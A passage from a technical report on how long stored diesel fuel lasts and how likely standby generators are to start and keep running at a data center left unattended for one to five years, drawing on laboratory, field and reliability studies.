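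### What the German guidance now recommends

BBK, Germany's civil-protection agency, rewrote its advice on emergency power after the study. The current edition, *Notstromversorgung in Unternehmen und Behörden* (2024), recommends low-sulfur heating oil with an additive package made for generators. If the engine's manufacturer requires diesel, the operator should order it without FAME and add a long-term stabilizer. A biocide alone is not enough, because it kills microbes but does not stop the fuel from degrading chemically.

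Heating oil may ignite less readily than diesel. Cetane number measures how readily a fuel ignites, and the diesel standard, EN 590, requires at least 51, while the heating-oil standard sets no minimum. Of 26 samples the German researchers checked, 15 reached 51 and ten fell between 45 and 51, a range in which some manufacturers say their engines run without trouble. The lowest was 42, and the generator that used it had passed all its test runs. An additive easily makes up the shortfall. The warranty is a bigger obstacle, so BBK advises operators to get the manufacturer's approval before using heating oil.

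BBK says FAME-free diesel is available on request in Germany. In Switzerland, MG Power Engineering found that dealers still offered it, although nearly all the diesel in circulation contained FAME. Ordering "heating oil" is no longer specific enough, because a 2024 revision of the standard allowed renewable components, according to BDH's *Flüssige Brennstoffe* (2026), a leaflet from the German heating industry. An operator should therefore specify a grade without FAME.

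The rest of BBK's advice deals with the causes found in the field:

- Test fuel without FAME at least every 12 months and fuel with FAME at least every 6, with samples from both the day tank and the main tank.
- Use stainless steel or aluminum for all fuel lines.
- During maintenance or test runs, empty the day tank as far as possible before refilling it from the main tank.
- Keep the fuel at 4 °C or above, because wax crystals can form below 3 °C in heating oil and summer diesel and block the filter.

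The last item limits how cold an operator can keep the fuel to slow oxidation. If an outdoor tank's heater fails in winter, the tank may hold sound diesel that cannot get through the filter until the weather warms up.

### How long each fuel can be expected to last

HVO, or renewable diesel, is vegetable oil or animal fat that a refinery has treated with hydrogen. It contains no FAME, and its molecules lack the weak points that make FAME oxidize, so it should keep at least as well as petroleum diesel. There is little direct evidence of this. Hartikka and colleagues saw no deterioration in pure HVO in their engine test, but they tested the effects of heat and pressure rather than years of storage. DWA (2026), the German water-management association, knows of no fuel-related faults in about 270 heating systems that run on paraffinic fuels of this kind or blends containing them, some of them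 for years. However, a boiler in regular use gets fresh fuel, which a standby generator may not. In 2024, Irawan and Pieperhoff still considered it an open research question how HVO behaves when it goes into a tank with residues of old mineral oil.

At an unattended site nobody can take a sample, so any judgment depends on the last test before the staff left and on the time and temperature since then. A year after the staff leave, FAME-free diesel that began in good condition is probably still usable in a clean, dry tank. Ordinary road diesel is closer to its limit, and fuel in warm day tanks, which the engines burn first, may already be past it. Spare generators offer little protection if all the tanks hold fuel from the same deliveries, since that fuel will tend to spoil at about the same time.

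None of these experiments simulated as long as five years of storage. The best American blends changed so little in three simulated years that some fuel would very likely still burn after five, but no operator could know whether theirs would without testing it.

The table gives planning values. The figures for 10 °C and 32 °C come from applying the doubling rule to the 21 °C figure, so they are less certain than that figure. MG Power Engineering gives no temperature for its figures, so the table assumes 21 °C.

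| Fuel | 10 °C | 21 °C | 32 °C | Source for the 21 °C figure | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum diesel without FAME | At least 2 years | At least 1 year | At least 6 months | Fioroni and colleagues, laboratory test | Two stable fuels in clean glass; upper limit unknown |
| Road diesel with up to 7% FAME | About 2 years | About 1 year | About 6 months | MG Power Engineering, guidance | 5% blends lasted 3 simulated years in the laboratory, but BSI found a third of field samples unusable |
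| Diesel with about 20% FAME that passes the 6-hour test | 32 months or more | 16 months or more | 8 months or more | Christensen and colleagues, laboratory test | Twelve blends in clean glass; a real tank may do much worse |
| Low-sulfur heating oil without FAME | About 6 years | About 3 years | About 18 months | MG Power Engineering, guidance | No aging test behind the figure; good field results, but from samples of unknown age |
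| HVO | At least 2 years | At least 1 year | At least 6 months | Inferred from FAME-free diesel | No long storage test; effect of old residues in the tank unknown |
| Diesel that nobody tested on delivery | About 8 months | About 4 months | About 2 months | Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, guidance | A cautious minimum that matches the worst of 13 NREL blends; most fuel lasts longer |

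## Checking for water, microbes and tank corrosion

Bacteria and fungi can grow in diesel only if the tank contains water. Most of the storage lives in the table above assume clean, dry fuel. Fuel with a layer of water beneath it may become unusable much sooner.

### How water gets in

Outside air enters a diesel tank through its vent whenever an engine draws fuel or the air above the fuel cools and contracts. Moisture in that air condenses on the cooler walls and roof and runs down into the fuel. Rain and groundwater can also leak in through a loose cap or a worn seal. The rest of the water comes with the fuel, either dissolved or as fine droplets that settle later. FAME increases the amount of water that can dissolve in the fuel.

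Water condenses slowly in a nearly full tank. If a 26,000-liter tank is 90% full and the air above the fuel warms and cools by 10 °C every day, the tank draws in about 90 liters of air daily. Even if that air is saturated at 20 °C and leaves all its moisture behind, the tank gains only a little over half a kilogram of water a year. A half-full tank could gain almost 3 kilograms. A full load of diesel at the European water limit of 200 milligrams per kilogram contains about 4 kilograms of water, although only part of that would separate from the fuel. These rough figures support the advice of Savannah River Nuclear Solutions to keep tanks topped up. At an unattended site, nobody replaces the fuel the generator burns, so each run leaves more room for damp air.

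Water is denser than diesel, so it collects at the lowest point of the tank.

### From slime to a blocked filter

Microbes live mainly where the water meets the fuel. They need water to grow, and the fuel just above it supplies food and dissolved oxygen. Fungi and oxygen-using bacteria soon use up the oxygen in the water, and bacteria that can live without oxygen grow underneath.

Microbes need very little water to grow in fuel, and they produce more water as they break the fuel down, so a small amount of growth can lead to more. Lee, Ray and Little (2009), in *Microbiological and Corrosivity Characterizations of Biodiesels and Advanced Diesel Fuels*, cite an experiment in which a fungus grew in kerosene with only 80 milligrams of water per liter, about half the European limit for diesel. After four weeks, the fungus had raised the water content to more than ten times that level.

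The damage usually develops in this order:

1. The microbes form a biofilm, a slimy mat that floats at the boundary and sticks to metal surfaces.
2. They release organic acids, such as acetic acid, into the water. Some of the acid evaporates and condenses with moisture on metal parts above the fuel.
3. The metal corrodes. Under a biofilm there is less oxygen than on the bare metal around it, and this difference sets up a small electrical cell that eats pits into the steel. Acid trapped under the film speeds this up.
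4. Pieces of biofilm, dead cells and rust break loose and form sludge. Diesel with 5% FAME can also loosen old sediment in a tank that used to hold conventional diesel.
5. The pumps carry the sludge to the engine's filters. When the filters block, the engine runs short of fuel and stops.

SKF's *Emergency Diesel Generators at Financial Processing Center Hospitals Airports etc*, an undated case from an engineering company, describes a failure of this kind at a credit-card processing center in North America. The center ran its generators for 30 minutes every quarter, but these short tests had not revealed the problem. When the grid failed, the generators took over normally, but they stopped four hours later and the computers went down. Black slime had plugged the fuel filters. Samples from the top and middle of the main tank were clean, while the bottom sample had a layer of free water and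 heavy microbial growth.

### What EPA found in 42 underground tanks

In 2007, owners of underground diesel tanks began to report fast, severe corrosion, often on metal above the fuel, where they had not seen it before. To find out how common this was, the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected 42 working tanks at 40 sites in January and February 2015 and published the results in *Investigation Of Corrosion-Influencing Factors In Underground Storage Tanks With Diesel Service* (2016). Twenty-four tanks were fiberglass and 18 were steel, but both kinds contain metal parts such as pump shafts and level gauges. The inspection teams lowered video cameras into the tanks and sampled fuel, vapor and, where they could, water. Three assessors then judged how much of the visible metal had corroded, looking mainly at the pump shaft.

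| Corrosion | Share of metal covered | Tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under 5% | 7 |
| Moderate | 5–49% | 17 |
| Severe | 50% or more | 18 |

Of the 42 tanks, 35 (83%) had moderate or severe corrosion. The owners had known about corrosion in fewer than a quarter of the tanks. The categories are less precise than they look, since the three assessors initially disagreed about 22 of the tanks.

The 83% figure does not apply directly to data centers because owners volunteered their tanks, EPA had asked for some with a history of corrosion, and none served emergency generators. A standby tank gets fewer deliveries, which means less new water and contamination, but its fuel sits much longer. EPA does not know whether the problem is better or worse in such tanks. Its web page *Corrosion of Internal Components in USTs Storing Diesel Fuel*, updated in April 2026, still gives no estimate for diesel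 tanks nationwide.

A corroded tank can also hold good fuel. The fuel with the fewest solids in the study, 2 milligrams per liter, came from a severely corroded tank. The amount of solids is a better guide than corrosion to whether an engine would run. Solids exceeded 20 milligrams per liter, the Savannah River limit for stored fuel, in 10 of the 42 tanks, and exceeded 100 in five of those.

EPA could not identify the cause of the corrosion. It found acetic acid, formic acid or both in the vapor of every tank, and ethanol in 38 of the 42 fuel samples. Diesel should not contain ethanol, but delivery trucks often also carry gasoline blended with ethanol and may not be empty when they load diesel. An earlier industry study of six tanks suggested that bacteria in the water turn this ethanol into acetic acid, which evaporates and corrodes the metal above. EPA considered microbes a likely contributor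 but did not test for them.

None of the factors the study compared, including the tank's age and material and the fuel's sulfur and FAME content, was a statistically significant predictor of corrosion. Solids and water in the fuel came closest to significance, but solids may be a result of corrosion rather than a cause. With only 42 tanks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study also provides little evidence about water at the bottom of the tanks, because the teams collected enough of it to analyze from only 11. In some of the others, the lowest point may have been under the pump, where the teams could not reach.

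### Whether low-sulfur fuel and FAME made things worse

The first reports came soon after 2006, when the United States began to cut the sulfur limit for diesel from 500 parts per million to 15. A connection is plausible because some sulfur compounds inhibit microbes, and the process that removes them may leave the fuel easier for microbes to digest. But refiners and distributors were also starting to use more FAME and ethanol, so we can't tell from the timing which change mattered.

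Lee and colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, kept several fuels over equal amounts of water for six months, with metal samples at the boundary. All the fuels with added FAME, from 5% up to pure biodiesel, developed visible growth. But carbon steel corroded fastest under ultra-low-sulfur diesel without any FAME, about 100 times as fast as under high-sulfur diesel. This comparison does not isolate the effect of sulfur, because the high-sulfur diesel turned out to contain FAME too and was unusually acidic. It does show that FAME-free diesel, which German guidance recommends for its chemical stability, does not protect steel in contact with water.

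Passman (2021), *Identification of Potential Parameters Causing Corrosion of Metallic Components in Diesel Fuel*, describes a later experiment that tested more factors at once. It was done for the Coordinating Research Council, which the US oil and car industries support. Researchers put steel strips in 128 jars, varied 11 factors, including water, microbes, sulfur, FAME, ethanol and several additives, and watched the jars for 12 weeks. According to NACS's *Diesel Fuel Storage Tank Study Identifies 11 Corrosion Factors* (2021), a summary from a fuel retailers' association that helped pay for the work, free water was essential to corrosion, but neither FAME nor sulfur had a significant association with it. DH United reports that corrosion was substantial within a week at the boundary between water and fuel.

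Twelve weeks may be too short to reveal slow effects of fuel chemistry. The role of water is well established, though, and reasonable evidence suggests that FAME encourages microbial growth. The evidence against low-sulfur fuel is still mostly that problems appeared around the time it was introduced.

### A year inside six Air Force tanks

Complaints about "bad fuel" increased in the US Air Force after it began using diesel with 20% FAME. *In situ Linkage of Fungal and Bacterial Proliferation to Microbiologically Influenced Corrosion* (Stamps, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2020) reports a year-long study of six Air Force storage tanks, three at each of two bases. The researchers hung racks of steel samples near the bottom of each tank and removed some every three to six months to identify the microbes and measure the corrosion. Staff had cleaned five of the tanks just before the study began,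 and none of the fuel contained a biocide.

Within six months, a dense mat of fungus covered samples from many of the tanks. One tank became so contaminated that staff took it out of service after nine months. The acid number of its fuel had risen from 0.17 at three months to 0.30, the US limit, at seven months and 1.51 at nine. In NREL's clean glass bottles, the 20% blends that met the US stability standard took at least 16 simulated months to reach the same limit.

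The tank next to it fared much better, although both were fiberglass, stood at the same fueling station and had just been cleaned. Steel in the second tank did not corrode faster than steel in sterile fuel by a statistically significant margin, and the acid number stayed just under the limit. Stamps and colleagues could not explain why particular microbes took hold in one tank and not the other, so tanks treated similarly may still age differently.

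The deepest pits formed under biofilms near the bottom and deepened by up to 0.21 millimeters a year, compared with about 0.02 millimeters in sterile fuel. At the faster rate, a pit would take about 28 years to go through a 6-millimeter steel wall. Over the one to five years that matter for an unattended site, blocked filters are therefore more likely than a hole in the tank, although thin or moving parts could fail sooner.

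These tanks were probably worse than average, because the bases already had recurring fuel problems, the fuel contained far more FAME than ordinary road diesel, and normal use kept bringing in new fuel. But the study shows that a freshly cleaned tank can go bad in well under a year. A smaller storage experiment, *Microbial contamination of diesel-biodiesel blends in storage tank*, also found that microbe numbers rose sharply after about 60 days, especially in a 20% biodiesel blend.

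### What maintenance involves

A technician first checks for water by lowering a "thief" into the tank. This is a metal sampler on a chain, with a valve that opens at the chosen depth. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions tells staff to rinse the sampler and bottles in clean fuel first, so that outside dirt does not spoil the result. They then check the sample for water, cloudiness and sediment. The sample has to come from the very bottom, as the card-processing center's tank showed.

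The European Data Centre Association recommends quarterly microbe tests, while Savannah River Nuclear Solutions advises testing only when staff suspect a problem. Regular testing seems the better choice for a data center because on-site kits take minutes and need no specialist training, according to Mission Critical's *How to prevent fuel contamination in generators*.

If there is water, someone has to drain it through a valve or pump it out. This is easier in a tank with a cone-shaped bottom, where all the water runs to one place. Removing the water takes away the microbes' habitat, so it does more lasting good than killing them.

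Biocides work in the water, where the microbes live. To help prevent growth, the Savannah River guide recommends adding a maintenance dose of 200 parts per million to new fuel, or about 5 liters for a 26,000-liter tank. A tank that already has fungus needs a stronger "kill dose." The dead material can block filters, so staff should ideally drain the tank afterward. A remote-controlled dosing pump could therefore make matters worse in a badly contaminated tank if nobody is there to remove the debris.

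A fuel polishing system removes water as well as particles. The circulating diesel passes through a water separator, where small droplets merge into larger ones and sink into a bowl. The European association suggests combining the separator with a 30-micron filter, followed by filters of 10 and 2 microns. The finer filters matter because hard particles of 5–10 microns can damage fuel injectors. The pump must move only about 155 liters an hour to treat a 26,000-liter tank in the recommended week.

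Automatic polishing could keep fuel usable somewhat longer at an unattended site, but the separator's bowl fills up, and the filters clog fastest in the most contaminated tanks. Polishing also leaves behind whatever sticks to the walls. Sediment and gum are so hard to remove, even with strong chemicals, that the European association wants every tank to have a manhole so that someone can scrub it. Thorough cleaning matters because Stamps and colleagues consider the microbes that survive in a colonized tank the likely source of later outbreaks.

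### How long an untended tank lasts

A dry tank can stay sound for a very long time. One steel tank in EPA's study was about 21 years old, and its shell was still in excellent condition. Its fuel contained just 3.2 milligrams of solids per liter and 48 parts per million of water. People had presumably maintained the tank, and the fuel was much newer, but the tank's condition shows that age alone does not cause corrosion. By contrast, a fiberglass tank installed in 2014 already had moderate corrosion on its metal parts in early 2015.

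At an unattended site, the condition of the tank when the staff leave matters more than how many months follow. If the tank is nearly full of FAME-free diesel and has just been drained of water, tested and treated with biocide, microbes probably won't stop the engines within a year. Condensation would add little water in that time, and pumps normally draw fuel from slightly above the tank floor. If there is already water and microbial growth at the bottom, the filters could block within the year, particularly if the fuel contains FAME.

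Five years is much harder to judge, because water keeps accumulating, the tank gets emptier, and nobody renews the biocide. The Savannah River guide describes a combination of stabilizer and biocide that the US military approves for up to 60 months of storage. The 60 months is an intended use rather than a test result, and it applies to depots where people can still check the fuel. Some tanks at a large site would probably last five years, but it would be unwise to assume that nearly all would.

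### One delivery, many engines

One contaminated delivery can disable many generators. At a site with a shared bulk tank, the bad fuel can reach every engine through the pipes. Separate tanks are safer, but trucks often top up many of them on the same visit. In the 100-megawatt example, short monthly tests use about 660 liters a year from each tank. Replacing that fuel in all 50 tanks takes 33,000 liters, or one to two truckloads, so one load containing water, microbes or ethanol could reach half the tanks or more.

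The small amount in each tank might do no harm at first. But if it adds water or microbes that the tank lacked, microbes can keep growing long after the delivery, and at roughly the same time in many tanks. The generators could then all pass a short test but fail within hours of each other in a long outage.

Savannah River Nuclear Solutions advises staff to test fuel before it leaves the truck. Staff take equal samples from the lowest point of each compartment, where water collects, and check for water and sediment, appearance, viscosity, density and flash point (the temperature at which the vapor can ignite). The driver waits for the results, or the site tests and secures the load in advance. The last delivery before a site becomes unattended is the most important one to test, because nobody will be there to correct a mistake.

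## Whether an untested generator will start

Clean fuel only helps if the engine starts. US hospitals must have emergency power within 10 seconds of losing the grid, starting from a cold engine, according to Joint Commission's *Generator*, guidance from a body that accredits them. A data center with five minutes of battery has more time, but it needs the same parts to work:

1. The controller signals the engine to start. Its logic can be wrong from the beginning, as in London, and its electronics age.
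2. The starter battery turns the engine. Until then, a charger running on grid power keeps the battery full.
3. The coolant heater has kept the engine warm, so that the fuel ignites quickly. If the heater has burned out, a start in cold weather takes longer and may fail.
4. Fuel fills the lines all the way to the injectors. A small leak can let in air and allow the fuel to drain back to the tank, and then the engine turns without firing. A clogged filter can have the same effect.
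5. The transfer switch or breakers close. Their moving parts can stick if they have not moved for years.

Cummins' *Quick Start Guide Operator* (2014) tells the operator to check the oil, coolant, battery, charger and coolant heater before starting, but nobody makes these checks when the generator starts automatically.

Trade sources broadly agree on why generators fail to start. EC&M's *Implementing a Standby Generator Maintenance Program for Diesel Engines* lists three main reasons: a start switch left in the "off" position, a flat battery, and a filter clogged by old or dirty fuel. EC&M's *Top Nine Reasons Generators Fail to Start* ranks the battery first, and FacilitiesNet ranks fuel second. These rankings seem to reflect technicians' experience more than systematic counts.

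Electronics usually last longer. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, reports that more than 90% of the original voltage-regulating systems on emergency diesel generators were still in service, but that their components had begun to fail more often in monthly tests and 24-hour runs.

### The starter battery

Most generators start with the same kind of flooded lead-acid battery as a car. It lasts five to six years in a car but only two to three beside a generator, according to Machine Design's *How to Fix the Weakest Link in Generator Reliability*. The article attributes the shorter life to float charge, the constant low charge that keeps a standby battery full. Over time, float charge weakens the plastic separators between the battery's thin lead plates. When a separator fails, the plates can short-circuit, often without warning.

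The article's author works for a company that sells chargers and starting systems, so he has an interest in making ordinary batteries look bad. But the main US standard for emergency generators, NFPA 110, points to similar lifetimes. In draft revisions to the standard, NFPA (2019), the National Fire Protection Association, recommends testing the internal resistance of lead-acid starter batteries twice a year and replacing them when the test shows they are worn. If nobody tests them, it recommends these replacement intervals:

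- 24 to 30 months if the battery spends significant time above 27 °C
- 36 to 60 months in cooler places

A battery next to a heated engine may well belong in the first group. According to Machine Design, NFPA 110 requires highly critical sites to replace batteries every two to three years, but the draft only recommends it.

Suppose a site replaces each battery every 30 months and the batteries' ages are evenly spread when the staff leave. One year later, 40% of them are overdue for replacement. With a 60-month interval, the share is 20%. After five years, every battery is due or overdue on either schedule. Some might still work, but few operators would rely on them. If technicians had instead replaced all the batteries at once, many could wear out at about the same time.

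A battery can also go flat long before it wears out. If the charger fails, the battery slowly loses its charge, and the generator's controls may drain it faster. Flooded batteries also lose water, and nobody can refill them at an unattended site. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five more reasons generators fail when you need them the most* adds that vibration, poor charging and temperature swings greatly shorten battery life.

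Remote monitoring helps only partly. A worn battery on a charger can show a normal voltage, which then collapses when the starter motor draws a heavy current. But voltage readings do reveal some problems. Caterpillar's *not ready to run event exposed* describes a customer who ran a generator for five minutes every day. Each start used more charge than the short run put back, until the engine could no longer run. Remote advisers saw the battery voltage falling and recommended longer runs, and the voltage recovered after the engine ran for 30 minutes. A remote operator could make the same change at an unattended site if the battery still had enough charge to start the engine.

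The chargers also need power during a long outage. In the plan for stretching fuel at a 1-megawatt load, engines run one after another for months, and the running engine needs to power the chargers and coolant heaters of the waiting engines.

### Which tests a timer can do

NFPA 110 applies mainly where a power loss could endanger people, so it does not automatically cover a data center's servers. It is still a useful reference because manufacturers' advice varied considerably and was often contradictory, according to Fehr's *Emergency Diesel-Electric Generator Set Maintenance and Test Periodicity* (2017).

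The main requirement is to run the generator under load at least once a month for at least 30 minutes. A diesel generator must reach operating temperature and carry either at least 30% of its standby rating or enough load to keep the exhaust at the manufacturer's minimum temperature. For a 2.5-megawatt generator, 30% is 750 kilowatts.

A generator that cannot reach this load in its monthly runs generally needs a yearly test at higher load. The Kansas Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Fire Fact 082 Generator Testing* says a contractor must run this test with a load bank, a set of large resistors that turns the generator's output into heat.

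Some sites have automated more of this. The Maryland Aviation Administration's *Emergency and Standby Power Systems* calls for a permanent load bank with automatic controls at each diesel generator that can absorb at least half the generator's rated output. It also requires a timer in the transfer switch that runs the engine under load for at least 30 minutes a week. The table shows how the main tasks divide between machines and people.

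| Task | How often | Without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the generator and starter battery | Weekly | Sensors can replace most of the inspection |
| Run the generator under load | Monthly | A timer can do it if there is enough load |
| Test the starter battery's internal resistance | Every six months | Usually needs a person |
| Run at higher load | Yearly, if monthly runs are too light | Possible only with a permanent load bank |
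| Open and close breakers above 1,000 volts | Yearly | Possible if they are motorized |
| Test those breakers under simulated overload | Every three years | Needs a person |
| Sample and test the fuel | Regularly, from the first fill | Needs a person |

NFPA's draft allows automated monitoring to replace the weekly inspections but not the monthly requirements.

A timer can also miss a fault in the start signal. The Joint Commission counts a monthly test as valid only if it begins with a real or simulated loss of power. If someone starts the engine first and transfers the load later, the test does not show that the system would respond to an outage. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-533* likewise says that a test should cut power to the relay that detects the outage, rather than bypass the relay and start the engine directly. A timer that only sends a start command would not have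 found the London fault, and even a proper test would have found it only with feed B's breaker open.

Frequent testing also wears the engine. Data Center Knowledge's report on Steve Fairfax's talk lists wear from starting cold engines as fast as possible among the three main threats to generator reliability.

### When test runs do harm

A diesel engine ignites its fuel by compressing air until it is very hot. At light load, the cylinders stay too cool to burn all the fuel, and the rest leaves as soot and unburned droplets that collect in the exhaust system. Mechanics call this wet stacking, and NFPA describes continuous black smoke as its usual sign.

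Below about 30% load, a generator's exhaust is unlikely to reach the manufacturer's minimum temperature (Minnesota Department of Health, 2016). Running at higher load clears out much of the deposit that builds up at low load, which is one purpose of the yearly load-bank test.

The English test schedule described earlier includes monthly runs at no more than 10% load, which may do little harm alongside two full-load runs a year. But if only the monthly runs continued after the staff left, the engines would keep collecting soot and never get hot enough to burn it off. These runs total about five hours a year, so they probably wouldn't stop an engine from starting within a year, but the effect over five years is harder to predict. An operator who expects to leave a site should therefore set the timer to run fewer engines at a time, each at 30% load or more, or install permanent load banks.

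Wet stacking could do more damage during the outage itself. If the load falls to 10 megawatts and all 50 engines stay on, each runs at 8% of its rating for days. Shutting down surplus engines, which the fuel estimate already requires, also avoids this.

### How often generators fail to start

Marqusee and Stringer define failure to start as the number of failed starts divided by the number of attempts. They give figures for three groups of generators:

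| Generators | Maintenance | Failure to start |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Good | 0.3% |
| PowerSecure, a US operator of small local grids | Good | 0.94% |
| Buildings in Hong Kong | Poor | 1.65% |

The nuclear figure does not apply to data centers. Most nuclear generators start on compressed air, while packaged generators at other sites typically use a battery and an electric starter. The nuclear figure therefore mostly excludes electric starting systems, which trade sources blame most often for failed starts. Nuclear plants also test and report on their generators under federal rules. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* found that the generators' failure rate was still falling in the ten years to 2020.

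PowerSecure's fleet is a better comparison. The data cover January 2016 to February 2019 and generators of 125 to 2,800 kilowatts, including the 2.5-megawatt size used in the 100-megawatt example. But PowerSecure also runs its generators to manage grid demand, and NREL reports that generators with such extra duties are more reliable because they run more often. A generator that sits idle between tests may have a failure rate somewhat above 0.94%.

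The Hong Kong figure comes from *Reliability of standby generators in Hong Kong buildings* (Du, Burnett and Chan, 2003), which followed 147 generators for an average of five years. The study used owners' fault records, which may have been incomplete. The engines are also old designs now, and Marqusee and Stringer caution that changes to diesel engines since the 1990s may have made older data unrepresentative.

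Poor maintenance seems to affect starting less than running. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* reports that some measures of reliability vary more than tenfold with the level of maintenance, but the rate at which the Hong Kong generators failed to start was less than twice that of PowerSecure's. This may be because even a neglectful owner replaces a dead battery once somebody notices it.

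None of these datasets covers generators that nobody touched for years. A rough extrapolation is possible if we assume that a generator starts once a month and that every failed start comes from a fault that developed since the last one. PowerSecure's rate then means that 0.94% of generators develop such a fault each month. If nobody repairs them, the share that won't start after *n* months is:

1 − (1 − 0.0094)ⁿ

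This gives 11% after one year and 43% after five. The Hong Kong rate gives 18% and 63%. Continuing the monthly tests would not improve these figures much, because a test helps only if somebody repairs the faults it reveals.

The formula may underestimate or overestimate failures. PowerSecure's engines probably start more than once a month, so faults may develop faster than the formula assumes, but some failures are chance events that a second attempt would overcome. The formula also uses a constant failure rate, although batteries become more likely to fail as they age. For one year without testing, a 10–20% chance of failing to start is a reasonable planning range. For five years, it is safer to assume that most generators with ordinary starter batteries will not start.

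The 100-megawatt site needs 40 of its 50 generators to carry the full load. On the day the staff leave, at PowerSecure's failure rate, there is a 38% chance that at least one generator fails to start but practically no chance that more than ten do. After a year, the chance that more than ten fail to start is about 1.5% at the 11% rate and 28% at the 18% rate. If more than ten failed, the site would have to cut its load, but most of its generators would still work.

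These calculations treat each failure as independent, which is optimistic because batteries of the same age, fuel from the same delivery or an error in a shared controller can stop many engines at once. According to Fairfax, generators played a role in 45–65% of outages even at data centers that had one spare generator.

### Shutdowns that lock the engine out

An engine that starts can still shut itself down within seconds. NFPA's draft requires the controls to stop the engine and lock it out, so that it cannot restart automatically, if any of these things happens:

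- The engine does not start within the set cranking time.
- Oil pressure is too low.
- The engine is too hot.
- The engine runs too fast.
- Someone presses the remote manual stop.

The lockout protects the engine. Without oil pressure, for example, bearings can fail within minutes. At a staffed site, a technician reads the fault message, fixes the cause and resets the controller.

Whether somebody can reset a generator remotely after a fault shutdown depends on the installation. In the NFPA draft, the "automatic" setting lets a remote contact start and stop the engine, but the "off" position of a switch on the control panel resets the safety devices. A site can meet those requirements without any remote reset. Kohler's *How do I reset my controller after a fault shutdown?*, instructions for home generators, gives a single procedure for fault shutdowns. The owner corrects the fault, then presses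 a button on the panel or clears the fault through its menu. This leaves the controller in "off" mode, and the owner has to press "auto" before the generator can start by itself again. Larger generators can work similarly. For example, a Cummins control panel has a switch that the operator uses to reset faults.

A data center may have connected the reset function to its control network. Even then, what a remote reset can achieve depends on the fault:

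| Shutdown | Possible causes at an unattended site | Likely benefit of a remote reset |
|---|---|---|
| Failed start | Weak battery, air in the fuel line, clogged filter | Another attempt, if the battery has enough charge |
| Low oil pressure | Oil leak, worn pump, faulty sensor | None, unless the sensor is at fault |
| Overheating | Coolant leak, broken fan belt, blocked radiator | Perhaps a short run at lower load after cooling |
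| Overspeed | Faulty speed control or sensor | Little, and a restart could wreck the engine |

A remote operator may not be able to tell a faulty sensor from a real loss of oil. It is sensible to leave the doubtful engine off when there are many spares, but an operator with only one or two left might start it anyway and risk destroying it, because it would otherwise be useless.

Lockouts also make automatic testing riskier at an unattended site. If a faulty sensor stops an engine during a monthly test and there is no remote reset, that generator will not start in a later outage, even though nothing else is wrong with it.

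## How long a generator runs before it needs a mechanic

An engine that starts can still stop hours or weeks later. Some failures, such as a split hose or a faulty sensor, can happen at any time. Others become likely after a certain number of running hours, as the engine uses up its oil and its filters clog.

### The survival formula

Marqusee and Stringer estimate the chance that a generator is still running *t* hours into an outage as:

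S(t) = A × (1 − F) × e^(−t/MTTF)

*A* is availability, the chance that the generator is not out of service for maintenance or repair when the outage begins. *F* is the chance that it fails to start. The last term is the chance that the generator, once started, keeps running for *t* hours, where MTTF is the mean time to failure in running hours.

The recommended values for a well-maintained diesel generator are 99.5% availability, a 0.94% chance of failing to start and a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 1,100 hours. The chance that it is available, starts and runs for two weeks (336 hours) is therefore 0.995 × 0.9906 × e^(−336/1,100), or 73%. An earlier analysis, *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, put this chance at 80%, which corresponds to an MTTF of about 1,600 hours.

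An MTTF of 1,100 hours is longer than a typical engine runs, because a few very long runs raise the average. Under this formula, half of the engines that start fail within about 760 hours, or 32 days.

MTTF is also easy to confuse with the mean time *between* failures, which counts all the hours in a generator's life, including idle ones. A US Army database lists that figure as 31,497 hours, or about three and a half years, mostly idle. Anyone who put it into the formula by mistake would conclude that a generator has a 97% chance of lasting two weeks.

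At an unattended site, the first two terms get worse with time because nobody repairs generators that break down. If 10–20% of generators fail to start after a year without testing, as estimated above, a given generator's chance of starting and then running for two weeks falls to 59–66%, even if the MTTF has not changed.

### Where the failure rates come from

Marqusee and Stringer found four sets of records that separate running failures from failed starts. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula to each set, using the recommended availability in every case. The failure-to-start rate is 1.65% for Hong Kong and 0.94% for the others.

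| Generators | Size | Upkeep | Generator-years | MTTF | Chance of lasting 2 days | Chance of lasting 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr's sample | 10–2,000 kW | Good | 1,281 | 1,662 h | 96% | 81% |
| PowerSecure | 125–2,800 kW | Good | 5,327 | 942 h | 94% | 69% |
| US nuclear plants | Mostly 250 kW–5 MW | Good | 1,790 | 636 h | 91% | 58% |
| Hong Kong buildings | 80–1,500 kW | Poor | 790 | 61 h | 45% | Under 1% |

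The recommended 1,100 hours comes from combining the first two groups, which are fairly modern generators of common sizes. Marqusee and Stringer leave out the nuclear plants' generators because they are larger than those most buildings use. Data centers do use generators of two to four megawatts, though, so the nuclear figure of 636 hours is a sensible cautious value for them. It may even be slightly too high, since it excludes failures in the first hour of running. However, neither the nuclear data nor Fehr's showed a significant effect of size on reliability.

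Maintenance seems to matter far more. A Hong Kong generator was more likely than not to fail within 48 hours, and its mean time to failure was about one-eighteenth of the recommended value. Older engines and incomplete fault records may explain some of that gap, but it is much too large to be chance. The gap in failed starts was much smaller. A monthly half-hour test can show that an engine starts, but it may never reveal a cooling system that fails after ten hours.

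The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Engineers often describe the life of a machine with a "bathtub" curve, in which failures are common at first because of manufacturing defects, then level off, and finally rise as parts wear out. Marqusee and Stringer assume the generator is on the flat part of the curve. Under this assumption, an engine that has run for 1,000 hours on the same oil is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that a mechanic has just serviced.

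That is reasonable for a short outage but optimistic for a long one without maintenance. Standby generators usually run for less than 100 hours a year, so the records are mostly of short runs with chances for maintenance in between. Marqusee and Stringer assume no routine maintenance during the outage, but they intend their estimates only for outages of up to two weeks.

The assumption also becomes less realistic the longer the generator stands idle beforehand. Hoses and seals age even when the engine is off, and coolant gradually loses the additives that prevent corrosion. None of the datasets shows how quickly this lowers the MTTF. One missed annual service probably would not reduce a PowerSecure generator's MTTF to the Hong Kong figure of about 60 hours, so a few hundred hours is a plausible guess after one year. After five years, the Hong Kong figure is a better starting point, and the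 true value could be lower still.

### What spare engines add

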